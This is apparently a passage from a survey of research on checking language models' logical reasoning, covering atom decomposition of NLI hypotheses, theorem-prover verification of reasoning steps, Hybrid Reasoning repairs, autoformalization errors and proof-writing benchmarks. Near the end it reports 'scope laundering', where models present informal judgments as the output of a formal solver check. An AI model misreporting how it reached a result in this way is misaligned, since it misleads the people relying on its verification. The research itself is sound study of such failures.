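When a model answers Uncertain on an item that has a valid proof, the label alone doesn't show whether the model made an invalid inference, searched in the wrong direction or stopped too early. To find out, researchers either compare the model's answers with one another or give its written steps to a theorem prover.

### Splitting the hypothesis into parts

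A hypothesis usually makes several claims, and a model that understands the whole should give the parts compatible labels. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, tested this on 1,000 SNLI items. Llama 3 8B split each hypothesis into short statements called atoms, about three per item. In one item, the premise describes two young men climbing a tree, and the hypothesis is that two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee. The premise entails the atom "There are people climbing a tree", but it leaves open whether they are brothers and whether they want a Frisbee, so the hypothesis as a whole is neutral.

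A model's label for the whole item had to fit its own labels for the atoms:

- If the premise entails the hypothesis, it must entail every atom.
- If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it must contradict at least one atom.
- If the hypothesis is neutral, at least one atom must be neutral and none may be a contradiction.

The entailment rule always holds, because a premise that entails a hypothesis also entails everything that follows from the hypothesis. The contradiction rule has exceptions. For example, "Only one of Anna and Beth came" contradicts "Anna and Beth came" but doesn't settle whether Anna came or whether Beth came. Such cases are probably rare among image captions, but they would be common in logic puzzles.

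Each model also judged whether the hypothesis really entailed each atom, and the researchers ignored atoms that it rejected.

| Model | Accuracy on whole items | Label fits the atoms | Fits, when the label is right | Fits, when the label is wrong | Accuracy if the atoms decide the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 59.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 89.6% | 74.8% | 81.9% |
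| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 46.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% | 41.2% | 82.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 85.9% | 54.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 46.9% | 74.9% |

Between 12% and 26% of the labels conflicted with the model's own verdicts on the parts (atoms). Even correct labels conflicted at least 10% of the time. About three-quarters of GPT-4o's wrong labels agreed with its verdicts on the atoms, so most of its errors probably came from a consistent reading that differed from the gold label, rather than from careless slips. People often dispute SNLI labels, so some of those readings may be defensible.

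A conflict doesn't prove that the label was a guess, because the atoms can be harder to judge than the whole sentence. Some have odd wording, such as "The thing the person is eating is a sandwich", and some no longer clearly refer to the people in the premise. Deriving the label from the judgments on the atoms lowered every model's accuracy by 2 to 9 points.

In one conflict, the premise is that a man is cycling down a paved trail, and the hypothesis is that he is riding on the sidewalk. GPT-4o labelled the hypothesis neutral, which seems right. It then wrongly judged that the hypothesis does not entail the atom "The thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk", so the researchers dropped that atom, the only one that could have been neutral.

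### Right answers without a proof

A stricter check is to test each sentence of a model's written reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate the premises, the conclusion and every reasoning step into first-order logic. Vampire, a theorem prover, then tried to prove or refute each step from the premises. Finally, the system looked for a set of true steps that together settled the conclusion.

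A model can answer correctly without proving its answer, either because its steps are all true but leave a gap or because some are false and the rest are insufficient. On one ProofWriter item, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both answered correctly, but only GPT-4o gave a complete proof. Two of GPT-3.5's steps had no support in the premises, another contradicted them, and the rest did not establish the answer. GPT-4o used three premises that GPT-3.5 had not used.

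Zheng and colleagues collected 10,830 chains of thought from ten models. Reasoning models, especially DeepSeek R1, wrote more coherent chains than general chat models, although the two groups' answers were about equally accurate. Two models with the same benchmark score can therefore differ in how often they give a valid argument for the answer.

The researchers excluded items with the gold label Unknown and filtered out hedged sentences such as "Wren is not necessarily a gorpus". Their results therefore don't cover the reasoning behind correct neutral labels. But when they asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 to judge the steps without a prover, both models often confused steps that the premises refute with steps that the premises leave open.

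### Finishing the model's proof

Canoğlu and Qara use a theorem prover to correct Uncertain verdicts, a method they call Hybrid Reasoning. The model lists its claims in a proof tree and cites the premises or earlier claims that support each one. It then translates each claim and its support into first-order logic, so that the prover, Prover9, can check every claim separately. The method never changes a True or False verdict. If the verdict is Uncertain, the first successful proof changes it to True if it proves the hypothesis, or to False if it proves the negation.

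One ProofWriter item has the hypothesis "Bob is green". These are the premises that matter:

- Bob is cold, and Bob is red.
- Anyone who is cold is smart.
- Smart people are furry.
- Furry, red people are big.
- Big people are kind.
- Anyone who is kind and big is not green.

The gold label for "Bob is green" is False. Bob is cold, so he is smart, and therefore furry. He is also red, so he is big, and therefore kind. Because he is kind and big, he is not green. Grok 4.3 derived only that Bob is smart and answered Uncertain, on the grounds that nothing connected Bob to being green or not green. The prover accepted Grok's one step, failed to prove that Bob is green, proved that he isn't, and changed the label from Uncertain to False.

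Canoğlu and Qara tested five models on 182 FOLIO items, 225 ProofWriter items and 210 ProverQA items. ProverQA was the hardest set, with proofs of six to nine steps and about 18 premises per item. The table gives accuracy for the model's own verdict and for the final label.

| Model | FOLIO, own | FOLIO, final | ProofWriter, own | ProofWriter, final | ProverQA, own | ProverQA, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
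| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2% | 88.5% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 74.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 74.7% | 87.4% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 57.6% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 82.4% | 89.0% | 71.1% | 95.1% | 52.9% | 78.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.6% | 88.5% | 83.1% | 96.9% | 65.7% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 84.6% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 96.9% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Average | 82.3% | 88.4% | 87.4% | 96.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% |

On ProverQA, the average chance-corrected score rose from 0.48 to 0.68. A fourth dataset, PrOntoQA, has only two labels and was too easy to be informative, because every model's own verdicts were at least 99.5% accurate.

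Nearly all the errors the prover could fix were missed proofs. On ProverQA's True and False items, the models answered Uncertain 47.4% of the time and gave the opposite label 1.4% of the time. This is the same imbalance as on JustLogic, but larger than GPT-5.5's.

On average, writing out the reasoning did not help the models on ProverQA. They scored 65.0% when the prompt asked for a short chain of thought before the label and 65.4% when it asked for the label alone. The effect varied widely by model, with Gemini gaining 10 points from the chain of thought and Grok losing 8. The comparison doesn't show how the models perform without reasoning, because each kept the same built-in reasoning settings under both prompts and could still reason before answering when asked only for the label.

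### How close the models came

The prover accepted 93% of the models' steps across the three datasets. When models wrongly answered Uncertain on ProverQA items that had a proof, 71% of their proof trees contained no rejected step. But those trees averaged only 4.9 steps, against 8.7 for correct True and False verdicts, so the models seem to have stopped about halfway through the proof. The result on FOLIO is less clear, because about a quarter of the mistaken Uncertain verdicts came with no steps.

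The prover did not need most of these steps. When Canoğlu and Qara let it work from the premises alone, the average on ProverQA was 77.0%, so the prover's own search accounts for 12 of the 13.8 points gained. The model's steps added under two points on ProverQA, 1.5 on FOLIO, and nothing on ProofWriter. In the example about Bob, the prover could have refuted the hypothesis without Grok's step. A successful repair shows that a proof existed. The length and quality of the model's steps are better evidence of how close the model came to finding one.

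The prover changed 378 labels across all four datasets. Of these changes, 326 corrected an error, 19 introduced one, and 33 replaced one wrong label with another.

Some of the helpful label changes were luck. When a translation error makes the premises contradict one another, the prover can prove anything from them. It tries the hypothesis before its negation, so in that case it always changes the label to True. Canoğlu and Qara found 69 such changes, of which 28 were correct only because the gold label was True. Excluding all 69 leaves 298 helpful changes and 6 harmful ones.

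One of the bad repairs began when GPT-5 Nano mistranslated a premise in a ProverQA item. The premise was that everyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults, but not both, can express themselves, and the translation left out the "not both". Michelle does both, so the translated premise implied that she can express herself, contradicting another premise that she can't. The prover derived from this contradiction that Michelle is creative, although the correct label is False.

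The method never changes a verdict of True or False, even a wrong one. This leaves few errors uncorrected, because only 83 of 3,085 predictions on the three-label datasets were wrong verdicts of True or False. When the researchers let the prover overrule True and False verdicts, it corrected three wrong ones but changed seven correct ones to wrong answers.

Some of these errors are also open to dispute. The premises of one item place Beijing in northern China, and the hypothesis places it in southern China. The model answered False, and most readers would agree. The gold label is Uncertain, and the prover rejected the model's last step because the premises don't rule out a city being in both regions.

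Canoğlu and Qara believe that another FOLIO label is wrong. One premise says that some restaurants without take-out service receive many negative reviews, and the other premises imply that Subway doesn't receive many. The hypothesis that Subway has no take-out service has the gold label False, which would follow only if the premise said "all" instead of "some". DeepSeek V4 Flash answered Uncertain, which is correct for the text as written, but was marked wrong. The researchers had already removed 22 FOLIO items with known errors.

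### Errors in translating to logic

A prover's answer is reliable only if the formulas it receives accurately translate the original sentences. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary sentences into formal logic, is therefore the weak point of all these systems. Two well-known systems from 2023 translate the whole problem at once. Logic-LM has a language model write the problem in a formal language, passes it to a solver, and can revise the translation if the solver returns an error message. LINC has a language model produce several translations and takes a majority vote of the prover's answers.

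Canoğlu and Qara ran both systems with their five models, alongside a simpler baseline that translates the problem once. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80.0% | 83.2% | 65.4% |
| Chain of thought | 80.9% | 87.0% | 65.0% |
| One translation of the whole problem | 77.5% | 97.2% | 71.5% |
| LINC | 78.0% | 96.4% | 64.8% |
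| Logic-LM | 83.1% | 81.6% | 73.9% |
| Hybrid Reasoning | 88.4% | 96.8% | 78.8% |

Translating the whole problem worked best on ProofWriter, where the sentences are short and machine-made. On FOLIO, where people wrote the premises, translation did worse than asking the model directly. Logic-LM's scores partly reflect the model's chain-of-thought answers, which it uses when the translation fails. The researchers also had to adapt both older systems to datasets their designers had not covered, which may have slightly lowered their accuracy.

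A theorem prover can process a translation that doesn't preserve the original meaning. Zheng and colleagues found that the prover Vampire could process 96% of GPT-4o's FOLIO translations, but its verdict matched the gold label on only 71% of those. 88% of the translated premises were logically equivalent to the reference formulas. If each item has about five premises and errors are independent, only about half the items would have every premise right. The verdicts matched more often than that, presumably because some errors were in premises that the conclusion doesn't depend on. On the study's two machine-written datasets, the verdicts matched at least 99% of the time.

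Smaller models translate much less reliably. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) tested three small open models on individual sentences. About 66% to 74% of the translations were right on three machine-written benchmarks, but only 23% were right on a new set of long sentences. Using a language model to check the formulas didn't solve the problem. The best of these judges accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas in the new set, but also half of the wrong ones.

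Clark and Katz's checker uses a hand-written grammar of English to work out what a sentence can mean, and accepts a formula only if a solver proves it equivalent to one of those readings. A reasoning program that used only accepted formulas made no errors on the questions it answered. But it could answer a question only if every premise had an accepted formula, so it answered just 25.5% of ProofWriter questions and 56.7% of PrOntoQA questions.

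Some sentences have more than one correct translation into logic. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that all the students read the same one. If the hypothesis is that all the students read the same book, the label is neutral on the first reading and entailment on the second. A dataset that stores one formula per sentence can represent only one of these readings.

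### Labels that don't come from the formulas

Ling and colleagues' experiments raised the possibility that a model can reason to the right answer and still label the item Unknown. Wang and colleagues found a different mismatch in their study of contracts, where they ran the solver Z3 on the models' formulas and compared its results with the labels the models reported. The models reported entailment or contradiction when the solver's result was neutral, at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5 72B. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% without the inputs that the solver couldn't process. The researchers call this "scope laundering", because the model presents an informal judgment as the output of a formal check.

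The informal judgments were nonetheless more accurate than the solver's results for all five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reported labels were right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the solver's. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 64.2% and 45.3%.

The solver often received faulty input. After three attempts to repair the code, 28.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still unusable, though none of Claude's were. Models also added assumptions that the contract did not contain. One translation of a premise that only obliges a party to return materials on request added permissions and clauses about obligations that outlast the agreement. A reported label that differs from the solver's result may therefore be right, but the formulas don't justify it.

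### Writing whole proofs

No translation is needed if the premises are already in symbols. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use such premises in ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks on which they tested 24 models released between late 2024 and spring 2026. In most of the proof-writing tasks, the model has to derive a conclusion in a small formal language, where each step applies one rule of inference. A program checks the proof, ignoring trivial slips in notation, and identifies the first real error.

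On one of the simpler proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%, though the three models were within four points on a standard mathematics test that grades only final answers. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, though o4-mini scored at least 78% on both formats in LogiEval. A model can evidently choose labels well without being able to write formal proofs, but unfamiliar notation also adds difficulty unrelated to logic.

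By May 2026 the best models did well on several of the basic tasks, but the hardest remained far from solved. Many failed proofs had a good overall plan but contained errors in the details. Models also often wrote an invalid step in a proof, then rejected the same step when the researchers asked separately whether it was entailed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found this inconsistency even in top models. A short NLI item requires a similar judgment about a single inference, so a model may answer it correctly and still make the same error in a long argument.

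Stronger models can reason accurately through longer arguments. Four of the five models in the Hybrid Reasoning study were small, cheap versions, and Grok 4.3 ran at low reasoning effort. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gives results for eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on yes-or-no deduction problems of increasing depth. Most models' accuracy fell sharply after depth 10, and several approached the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 up to depth 12 but was near chance by depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and declined at depths 20 to 22.

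If those depths are comparable to the number of steps in a ProverQA proof, both models should handle its six-to-nine-step proofs much better than the five cheaper models did. However, the test has no Uncertain option, so it can't show whether they would choose that answer when they can no longer follow the reasoning.
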